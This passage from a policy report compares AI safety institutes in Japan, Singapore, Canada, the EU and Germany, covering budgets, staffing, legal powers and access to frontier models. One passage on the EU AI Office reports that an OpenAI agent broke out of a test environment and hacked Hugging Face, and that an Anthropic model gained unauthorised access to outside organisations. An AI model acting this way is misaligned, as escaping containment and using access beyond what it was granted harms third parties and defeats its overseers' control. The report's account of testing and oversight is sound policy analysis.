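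The savings are smaller than they look, however, because other agencies pay for the salaries and laboratories, and the institute has to ask them for staff time. When Japan decided it wanted tests after all, it needed a budget 23 times as large and first had to build somewhere to run them. Two years of producing guides had given it contacts and some knowledge of the field, but not a testing team, which takes longest to assemble.

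An institute assembled from existing agencies should at least be hard to get rid of, because those agencies have other reasons to exist. Japan's has lasted from Kishida's government to Takaichi's, and Takaichi wants to enlarge it. An institute's name and coordinating role are more fragile than the agencies themselves. In France, the prime minister announced a new national authority for digital affairs and AI on 30 April 2026, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. If the government wanted to give that authority INESIA's role, it would not have to abolish an institution, and ANSSI and Inria would carry on much as before. South Korea's statute gives its institute better protection.

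Divided authority has done more damage, at least in Japan. J-AISI noted in a status report that Britain had put its institute inside a ministry to unify decisions on policy and technology, while in Japan the Cabinet Office works out policy with the relevant ministries. During consultations on the 2026 plan, people asked for a standing forum where the partner institutes could speak frankly, and worried that there was nowhere to discuss Japan's international position. These are basic functions of a coordinating body, and the institute had existed for two years. Giving the Cabinet Office a formal role in overseeing the institute requires a change in the law. In July 2026 the institute still named only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as overseers of its secretariat.

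The lack of frontier tests is defensible. Britain and the United States already test the leading models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a Japanese team of 31 would have added little. The team could add more by testing how models behave in Japanese, which British testers are less equipped to do. South Korea's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are sensible for the same reason. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Korean, or make mistakes about Korean law that foreign testers would miss.

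This defence works as long as the countries with frontier testers share what they find. A weapon recipe is as dangerous in Japan as in Britain, and a government that cannot run the tests has to trust another's results. Japan's Cabinet Office apparently no longer wants to depend on others in this way. In its survey of other countries, it describes Britain and the United States as having built their own capacity to evaluate models, groups France with the EU as rule-makers, and groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada, which work through open-source tools and the research community. For Japan it proposes a mixture, in which companies and public institutes develop benchmarks together and the government learns to run the tests itself.

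## Singapore and Canada: institutes that work through universities and research grants

Singapore and Canada pay for safety research and some testing but leave much of the expertise in universities and research institutes. Singapore named an existing university centre its national institute. Canada opened an office in a ministry and funds researchers elsewhere. On paper, each institute has about 10 million local dollars a year (roughly £5 million to £6 million), less than a tenth of the UK institute's budget. Singapore's figure was also meant to cover more than AI safety.

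### Singapore's university centre

Nanyang Technological University set up the Digital Trust Centre in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its early subjects were data sharing, privacy protection and digital identity, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The National Research Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and communications, funded it. The figure of S$10 million a year presumably comes from dividing the S$50 million by the five years given in The Edge Markets' *Singapore to invest S$50 mil over next five years*.

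The grant started on 1 October 2022, almost 20 months before the government designated the centre as its AI safety institute on 22 May 2024. It pays for everything the centre does, including work with companies on marketable products and the training of 100 researchers. The grant could therefore contribute at most S$10 million to AI safety in an average year. That figure excludes whatever IMDA spends on its own staff and tools.

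More research money may follow. The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026) reports that the government has set aside S$1 billion for public AI research from 2025 to 2030. In its May 2026 strategy, *NAIS update*, the government promised to invest in safety and security research, partly through new AI research centres. The S$1 billion covers AI research of every kind, so it is a poor guide to what the institute will receive.

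According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, IMDA develops basic policy and deals with other governments, while the university centre leads the research. They share the technical testing. Britain's agreement with Singapore follows the same division. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* names IMDA and the British science ministry as the government partners, and the Digital Trust Centre and the UK institute as the safety institutes. The UK institute has its policy staff and testers in one organisation, whereas in Singapore the university centre has to pass a worrying result to a regulator before anyone can act on it.

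### Testing products and languages

Much of Singapore's testing concerns finished products. In 2023 the government launched the AI Verify Foundation, which develops open-source testing tools and had more than 250 corporate members by May 2026. One of its tools, Project Moonshot, combines standard tests with red-teaming. The foundation also runs a scheme in which independent firms test applications built on AI models for the companies that use them. By May 2026 the scheme had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors.

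Companies volunteer for this scheme because they want to know whether their product works, so the government doesn't have to negotiate for access. The results can help a bank decide whether to let a chatbot talk to its customers, but they are much less useful for finding out whether the next frontier model could help someone build a weapon. Singapore is also helping to write an international standard for testing generative AI, which could spread its methods well beyond the 30 applications.

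The institute's work on languages is closer to frontier testing. In early 2025 Singapore published a report produced with Japan on whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The tests covered ten languages and five categories of harm. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* lists Cantonese, Farsi and French among the languages, and notes that Singapore brought in language experts as well as technical ones from other institutes in the Network.

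Singapore has since studied the tests themselves. It worked with the Japanese institute on translating local safety tests, and with the Canadian institute on whether "LLM judges" are consistent across languages. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers so that people don't have to read thousands of them. If the judge is stricter in one language than in another, a model can appear safer in the second language even though only the grading differs.

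The Singaporean and Korean institutes jointly studied whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks. The Singaporean institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting AI think for them. This work suits a university because it needs linguists and social scientists as well as engineers, and researchers can do most of it with commercially available models.

### Singapore's access to frontier models

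In May 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked whether the government had access to Anthropic's Mythos. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered that the government did not, and so could not test the model. It was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and conversations with AI companies and with partners who did have access. The Cyber Security Agency was leading this assessment. The ministry did not mention the AI safety institute in its answer, though Mythos was the most worrying model of the year so far.

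The ministry played down the gap, saying that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber capabilities and was more widely available, and that open models would probably catch up within months. If so, a small country can learn most of what it needs by testing a similar model a little later. That defence is reasonable for research, but less so for cybersecurity, where a few months' warning matters.

Singapore has since looked for ways to get access. On 12 June, IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft. TechNode Global reports that they will write a white paper with the Singaporean institute on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for testing. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, notes that Microsoft has its own model and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. But selling access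 to those companies' finished models does not by itself give Microsoft the right to share their unreleased ones.

Later that month the United States restricted exports of two Anthropic models. In July MDDI (2026) told parliament that access would continue to depend on export controls and geopolitics as well as on business decisions. It planned to use several suppliers, and argued that most users in Singapore did not need frontier models. That may be true, but a body that tests frontier models needs access to them.

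Anthropic signed its own memorandum with the ministry on 14 October, promising technical exchanges on evaluating its models. Its co-founder Ben Mann praised Singapore's long investment in testing. But at a press conference the same day, the company's head of policy for the region said that Singapore did not get priority access to unreleased Anthropic models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

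Even a large investment has not changed this. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, first invested in Anthropic in September 2025 and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The investment creates a possible conflict of interest, since a damaging report on an Anthropic model could cost the state money. The researchers have some distance from that interest because they work at a university.

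In its account of its own work, the Singaporean institute does not mention testing an unreleased frontier model. Anthropic's statement rules out priority access only to its own models, so another developer may have shared an unreleased model privately. But the memorandum with Microsoft suggests that in June 2026 Singapore was still working out how to arrange such access.

### Canada's two streams of research

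Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million for the first five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Reporting on the launch, The Logic contrasted Canada's plan with the model testing done by the British and American institutes.

A dedicated office in Canada's innovation ministry coordinates policy and international work. The research has two streams. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds projects researchers propose. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects the government chooses. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister from late 2025, lists the work each stream had started.

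| Stream | Projects | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, Catalyst Grants (high-risk research) | 10 | Misinformation, models that follow human values, safety in real use |
| CIFAR, Solution Networks (longer collaborations) | 2 | AI-generated material in the courts, bias against dialects |
| National Research Council | 13 | Deepfake detection, safe robots, autonomous agents, tests for AI models |

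CIFAR received C$27 million for its part. *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to the 12 projects in 2025, an average of C$200,000 each. That could pay for a few graduate students and some computing time, but it would be hard to run an uplift study with dozens of participants and a laboratory on that amount.

CIFAR's C$27 million probably comes out of the original C$50 million, which would leave C$23 million over five years for the National Research Council, the office and all the international work. At what the UK institute spends per employee, that would pay for seven or eight people. The minister's briefing gives no headcount for the institute, so this is only an indication of what Canada could afford. Canada chose the institute's design, but had little room in the budget for a different one.

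The institute's official briefing says it was still building up agreements with industry. The one agreement it names covers safety research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses. This gives the institute a domestic developer to work with, as France has in Mistral. But *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026) points out that although Canadian research shaped the industry, the biggest developers grew up in other countries.

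The Canadian institute joined evaluations that Singapore and Britain led, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and it helped publish the results of model tests at the Paris summit in February 2025. The briefing, which dates from late 2025, records no test of an unreleased frontier model, though the institute may have tested one since.

### Canada's new money and agreements in 2026

In September 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon defended Canada's record by pointing to a C$150 million investment in Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio's effort to build safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). The investment is three times the institute's initial five-year budget.

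The government is therefore betting more on making AI safe by design than on testing other people's models. If Bengio's team succeeds, the benefit could be far larger than that of another testing team. But ministers won't learn from the project what an American company's upcoming model can do.

Canada and Britain renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes it as combining Canadian research with British expertise in testing. The two governments agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

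This is a sensible division of work, and the intelligence channel gives Canada something Singapore lacks because it is outside the alliance. But the two governments agreed only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada signed two days after the first report that the White House had dropped its objection to British testing. If the objection had stood, Canada would have been relying on a partner without access to some of the newest models.

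Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney also signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations in September. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in November Canada joined the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also support. Shared commitments may make later agreements with those companies easier, but the institute would still have to negotiate access to each model.

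### What grants do well

Grants let a small institute study many subjects. Within about a year Canada had 25 projects, on subjects from courtrooms to robots, without having to hire a specialist in each. A team that has to test every major release would have little time for some of these subjects. For example, a court that admits a faked recording as evidence can do serious harm even if the model that made it is several years old.

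University researchers are also freer to criticise. They don't answer to a minister, and a company can't punish them by withholding a new model they never expected to receive. But their independence is limited because the government, and sometimes industry, funds their work. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre, for instance, is supposed to help companies develop products as well as study whether AI is safe.

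Funding universities also helps maintain a supply of researchers. The UK institute has lost several well-known leaders in three years, while a professor may train students in the same field for decades. However, those students may take jobs in California, and because most grants are temporary, the research base lasts only if the government keeps renewing them.

Britain gets many of these benefits too, because it funds outside research alongside its own testing. In July 2025 Canada and the UK institute signed a C$1 million partnership to fund research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK institute and its partners have awarded roughly as much through the Alignment Project as Canada gave its whole institute for five years.

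### Secrets and short deadlines

Grants are a poor way to get an urgent answer. CIFAR's first projects came seven months after the Canadian institute opened, and the two longer collaborations came after a year. The UK institute published its results on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. A ministry could agree contracts in advance so that a university team is ready when a model arrives, but it would have to pay the team even when there is nothing to test.

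Secrecy is harder to arrange at universities, which reward publication and usually open their laboratories to students and visitors from many countries. A company may not want to send an unreleased model there, and an intelligence agency won't want to share what it knows about weapons. Individual academics can get security clearance, but they also need secure rooms and computers, and have to accept that some of their best work may never appear in a journal.

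Canada's second stream could solve part of this problem. The National Research Council is part of the government, so it is a more natural place for classified work than a university. Some of its projects already involve agents and tests for AI models. The government could build a small testing team there and keep the CIFAR grants. In Singapore, the obvious candidate is the Cyber Security Agency, which already handles threat intelligence and led the assessment of Mythos.

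Little of this follows from having good researchers, as Canada shows. It has three national AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and Bengio was advising Britain's taskforce a year before Canada had its own AI safety institute. Many of the people who could design difficult tests already live there. But a professor with a grant to study misinformation has no duty to drop that work when a new model arrives, and probably has neither security clearance nor access to the model.

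Britain hired academics such as Yarin Gal part-time, to work alongside full-time engineers who could continue the work while the professors were teaching. Canada could make similar appointments at the National Research Council. It would need money for the engineers, and a developer willing to send them a model.

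## The EU AI Office: testing backed by a statute

The EU AI Office can legally demand a model, and a developer that refuses risks a fine, whereas Singapore and Canada have to negotiate for every unreleased model they want to test. But enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, and in the first four months the Office's known actions were requests for information. The EU obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September through negotiation.

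### A regulator among the institutes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act became law. The Office belongs to the Commission's digital department and has six units. The AI Safety unit does the work closest to the UK institute's. Another unit handles regulation and compliance, and others promote European AI research and innovation. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the Office also represents the Commission in the Network and in bodies such as the OECD and the G7.

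CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think tank survey, argues that the Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The Office was the only member of the Network with regulatory powers and had the widest remit. The Commission gave it an institute's duties only when governments announced the Network. CFG suggested that the Office concentrate on enforcement and leave safety research to a new scientific body.

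Keeping testing and enforcement in one office lets testers who find a problem take it to colleagues who can act on it. But companies may be less candid with a body that can fine them. The other institutes may also be wary of sharing results. The 2024 paper *AI Safety Institutes* warned that differences in legal mandate could make it harder for institutes to exchange data.

### The duties and their dates

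The AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises the duties. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Those with the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

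| Date | What changed for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models, without enforcement |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

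The amendment may still affect the Office's work on frontier models by giving the Office more to do. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explained in May that the draft would make the Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI in very large online platforms. A chatbot from a frontier developer would fall into the first group.

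A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta had not. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. It must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

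### From a request to a recall

The Act lets the Commission start with a letter and go as far as taking a model off the market.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, including a recall |
| 101 | Impose fines |

When the Commission requests information from a company under Article 91, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants and a deadline. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request.

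Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether the developer is complying, if the information from the first step was insufficient, or it can investigate a systemic risk to the EU. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before doing either. The second ground matters more for dangerous capabilities, because the Office does not need to show that the developer's information was insufficient.

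A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office a "qualified alert". The panel has 60 members, whose two-year terms began in June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission can also appoint panel members, without a separate selection procedure, to carry out evaluations.

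*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, sets out the rules on access. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. Its testers may get every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do. The UK institute also keeps its methods secret from developers, but it has no such power.

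If the results are bad, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one can be fined. A developer can also offer its own commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The official text applies the same 3% maximum to withholding information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1%. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

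In an emergency, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, a power with no equivalent at the UK institute. The Commission can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

#### Can the Office test a model before release?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) read the Act more narrowly, arguing that its research exemption covers developers' testing.

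The Commission can keep a model off the market, which suggests that it expects to act before some launches. But it can use this power only when there is an apparent breach of the Act, so the power does not settle which duties apply while a company is still testing. Article 92 does not require developers to submit each new model for testing. The Office has to choose a model, justify the request and set a deadline, and by then the model may already be on sale.

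### Staff, pay and money

In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 it still had just over 125. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that by June 2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in the safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Forkast put the total at roughly 165 in August.

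The total staff count doesn't show how many people can test a model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, slightly fewer than Virkkunen did. Even if all of them were technical staff, the unit would have about a third as many as the UK institute. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units together had 71 people in August, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring them to about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 in those two units.

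Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, explains why recruitment was slow. Advertised salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff also pay low taxes. Rigid pay scales left little room to offer more, and the Office had no exemptions like the UK institute's. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and the Office faced political pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited.

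Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn. The Office has since filled it. The Office has also recruited from Google and the University of Oxford, and one of its early specialists came from the UK institute. But at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

The budget is harder to compare. The usual figure of €46.5 million was money for setting up the Office, not an annual budget, and the Commission took it from existing budgets. It also covered the Office's many other jobs, so it doesn't show how much the EU spends each year on evaluating models. CFG expected the Office's funding to be stable because it has a law to enforce, but could not say how large that funding would be.

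Outside testers could make up for some of the shortage. The Commission can keep a standing list of independent experts and choose from it without a new competition. It must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This is sensible, but it could exclude some of the best candidates. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin, and many of them gain their experience by working for developers.

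In late 2026, the Office was still working out how to use outsiders. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations, in which the testers work inside the developer's company. An earlier workshop covered the qualifications and independence that such testers need.

### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the change from the earlier, very cooperative approach. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Office also opened channels for whistleblowers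 and for companies that build products on other developers' models.

Two accidents that summer gave the Office a more difficult case. An OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

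Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. It asked, for example, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. If the research exemption covers accidents during testing, the Office may be unable to punish a company for the kind of failure that most worries it.

The requests do show one advantage of a statute. When the voluntary documents were not good enough, the Office could ask again under threat of a fine. If the answers are still insufficient, it can move on to an evaluation under Article 92. By early December, there were no public reports that it had begun an evaluation or fined a developer.

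### How the EU obtained Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the first EU body to test Mythos 5. It is separate from the AI Office but supports the department the Office belongs to. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September 2026 that Anthropic had granted access and that ENISA was testing the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had received it three months earlier. The UK institute must have had it by July, because it discovered the accident in its own tests that month.

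The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He did not mention a legal demand. Anthropic knew the Commission could now fine developers, which may have helped, but the two sides had been negotiating since before August. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The spokesman did not say whether ENISA got Astra before its release.

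The AI Act also gave the Commission less leverage over Mythos, because the Act's main threat is exclusion from the European market and Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the public. The same is true of any model that a company considers too dangerous for general release, and these are the models governments most need to understand.

### The same model in London and Brussels

Suppose an American company has a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks and is about to launch it in Britain and the EU. The company invites the UK institute to test the model, but in the EU it does only what the law requires.

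| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| When it can start | Before launch, if the company agrees | When the Commission makes a lawful request, probably after launch |
| What it can learn | What the model can do, and how well its safeguards hold | The same, as well as how the company trained the model and assessed its risks |
| What limits it | The access and time the company offers | Legal procedure, and the skill and number of its testers |
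| What it can do with a bad result | Warn the company and ministers; publish | Require changes, restrict or recall the model, or seek a fine |

If the institute finds in those first weeks that the model can break into a company's network, the developer can strengthen the safeguards before release, or ignore the warning and launch on time. The Office would probably learn of the danger later, but it could then require the developer to fix it. It could also ask for the training details that British testers do not receive.

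The British institute and the EU AI Office would be more useful together. The institute could warn the Office which model to investigate first, and the Office could force a change that the institute can only recommend. But the company might be less open with the institute if it thought the Office would use its confidential test results as evidence.

### Which matters more, the law or the staff?

Critics argue that the Office's powers are of little use without staff to exercise them. A right to a model's weights is useless to a team that cannot run the model or design a difficult test. Christoph warns that enforcement could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but provides no useful information about safety. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

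The Office does not have to do all the testing itself. The law makes developers assess their own models, so a small team can check the developers' methods and concentrate on the worst cases. The team still needs people who can recognise a weak test, but fewer than the UK institute would need to repeat every test.

Defenders of the European approach can point to the UK institute's loss of access in September 2026. The institute had far more testers than the EU AI Office, but no right to the models that the US government had asked companies to hold back. A legal duty to provide access might have helped against that informal request, but not against a formal export ban. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, the European Commission had no power to lift the controls. It said they should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should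 not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

So far, skilled staff have produced more than legal powers have. Some developers told CFG in 2024 that they worked with the UK institute because it did the best work, and the institute's quick report on Mythos in April 2026 supports that view. The EU has had only a few months to enforce its rules, so its record may improve quickly. But if the Office uses Article 92 to demand access to a frontier model next year, it will need staff who can evaluate it.

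## Advanced democracies that set up no institute or waited

The EU AI Office supervises frontier models for all 27 member states, and few of them have a testing institute of their own. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists the places that had founded an AI safety institute by September 2026. The list includes India and Kenya but not Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland, New Zealand or any Nordic country, so wealth alone does not determine who has one. The list may be incomplete and could omit a small team inside a ministry.

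Australia and Germany at first had no institute, but Australia announced one in November 2025 and Germany decided to create one in June 2026.

### Supervisors and testers

Countries without an institute still have authorities that deal with AI. In Spain, for example, an agency called AESIA monitors the safe use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AESIA is a market supervisor, meaning it checks whether AI products obey the law. It might ask the maker of a hiring program for documents and order changes if the program discriminates. A testing institute studies the model itself and usually cannot order changes.

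| Country | Who does related work |
|---|---|
| Spain | AESIA supervises AI on the market |
| Italy | A 2025 law divides supervision between the digital agency and the cybersecurity agency |
| Netherlands | The data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023 |
| Ireland | Existing regulators supervise AI in their own sectors |
| Denmark | The Agency for Digital Government coordinates supervision under the AI Act |
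| Switzerland | The government decided in February 2025 to adapt its laws sector by sector |
| New Zealand | Existing regulators apply existing laws |

These authorities know their own markets and can act against a company that breaks the rules. But an authority that supervises hiring software or medical devices has little reason to learn how to get a frontier model to attack a bank.

### Reasons for going without

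Governments seldom have to explain why they did not set up an institute, so their reasons must partly be inferred from what they rely on instead and from the debates in countries that waited.

For Spain and other EU members, the obvious reason not to set up an institute is that the EU's AI Office already supervises the most capable models, and a second team in Madrid could repeat its work. But Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, point out that each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by how exposed any one country is. A model that could exploit a flaw in software used mainly by Spanish hospitals would worry Spain a great deal but might not be a priority in Brussels. Switzerland and New Zealand are outside the EU, so they cannot rely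 on the AI Office.

Some governments trust their cybersecurity agencies to handle the danger. This was in effect Germany's position before June 2026, since its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was the body talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. Even in the United States, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lacked access to Mythos, although the NSA was using the model and the US centre was reportedly testing it. New Zealand can rely on existing agencies with more confidence than most countries because it belongs to the Five Eyes and could receive sensitive reports through that alliance.

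Cost matters most to small countries. Proposals for the German institute range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, which is similar to the UK institute's budget. Sixty million euros is about 70 cents per person in Germany, but about €11 per person in Ireland or New Zealand. A frontier model is as hard to test in a small country as in a large one, so a small country can't save much by having fewer people to protect.

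Money would not solve the shortage of specialists. Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary German public sector pay can attract leading researchers, and cite a report by the payroll company Rise that pay for AI safety specialists has gone up 45% since 2023. A smaller country would be recruiting from the same few people as Britain and the EU, which started earlier.

New Zealand's 2025 AI strategy concentrates on helping businesses adopt AI rather than on developing the underlying models. A country that imports its models can still have reason to test them, because a model can attack its banks wherever the developer is based. The UK institute's best-known test was of an American model. A commentary on the website hey.paris questioned the need for an institute in Australia, arguing that testing systems already on sale elsewhere would be closer to documentation than to prevention, which is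 a fair point about timing.

The Netherlands had a strong reason to concentrate on present harms. Its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Testing frontier models would not have prevented this, so the country could reasonably spend its first money on supervising algorithms already in use. The case for doing only that is weaker now that frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, because the systems that cause present harms and those that pose frontier risks now overlap.

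### Germany changes course

In May 2024 Germany and Italy endorsed a statement at the Seoul summit in favour of developing AI safety institutes and links between them. Germany did not found one, and its National Security Council did not make its decision until 8 June 2026, more than two years later. Italy has not since appeared among the countries with an institute.

By then Germans were debating whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. A day after the decision, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that Germany would model its institute on Britain's and that the institute should quickly test new models such as Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. A group of researchers had already proposed a design in October 2025, so Mythos probably explains the timing of the decision better than it explains the idea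 of an institute.

The government began with what it called a virtual institute. The BSI covers the security of advanced models, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy, covers their safety. This team was at work by early August, and the government announced the institute on 31 August. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that it opened without a photo call or ceremony. So far the arrangement is closer to France's, which also relies on existing agencies, than to the British institute that Wildberger named as the model.

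#### How much should it cover?

In its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom argues that Germany is poorly prepared because the government lacks a detailed picture of what frontier models can do. Bitkom therefore wants an institute that is separate from existing bodies and limited to research on new systemic risks to Germany's security and sovereignty.

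According to Wählisch, researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want it to also cover privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as how employers, hospitals, public authorities and the police use AI. They think a public institute should study how AI affects people across society, including those who will never face a cyberattack by a frontier model.

Industry associations reply that other bodies already deal competently with labour law, data protection and ethics. They have an interest in saying so, because companies that use AI at work may not want another public body examining it. Their argument is still sound for a new institute with few staff. Germany already has privacy and employment regulators, but nobody in the country was testing unreleased frontier models. An institute that tried to cover everything at once might never build a team to do that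 testing.

The government seems to be moving towards a broader institute anyway. The June decision referred mainly to cybersecurity, but in August the government promised to widen the institute's subject matter in a second phase. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings to businesses and civil society. Pralle and colleagues warn that the unsettled mandate is already a problem, because a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model wants to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a future regulator.

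Choosing the BNetzA adds to this problem. The agency is central to enforcing the AI Act in Germany, so a developer might fear that it would pass on what the institute learned in confidence and prompt the European Commission to act. The government has said that the institute itself will not regulate. Pralle and colleagues would go further and allow it to share only general findings with the two agencies, not information about particular developers.

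Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the institute could find a serious danger and nothing would happen. He wants the government to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the EU AI Office, and when it should inform the public. It is hard to satisfy both demands fully, but a reasonable compromise would keep routine results confidential and require the institute to report certain serious types of danger, on a short list that developers would know before they handed over a model.

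#### Location, money and legal form

Several German states and cities wanted to host the institute. The Saarland promoted Saarbrücken, home to DFKI and the CISPA cybersecurity centre, and offered to pay the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament favoured Dresden or Darmstadt. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, to keep the institute close to the ministries it will advise. It has not decided where the larger institute will go, and the Saarland intends to try again.

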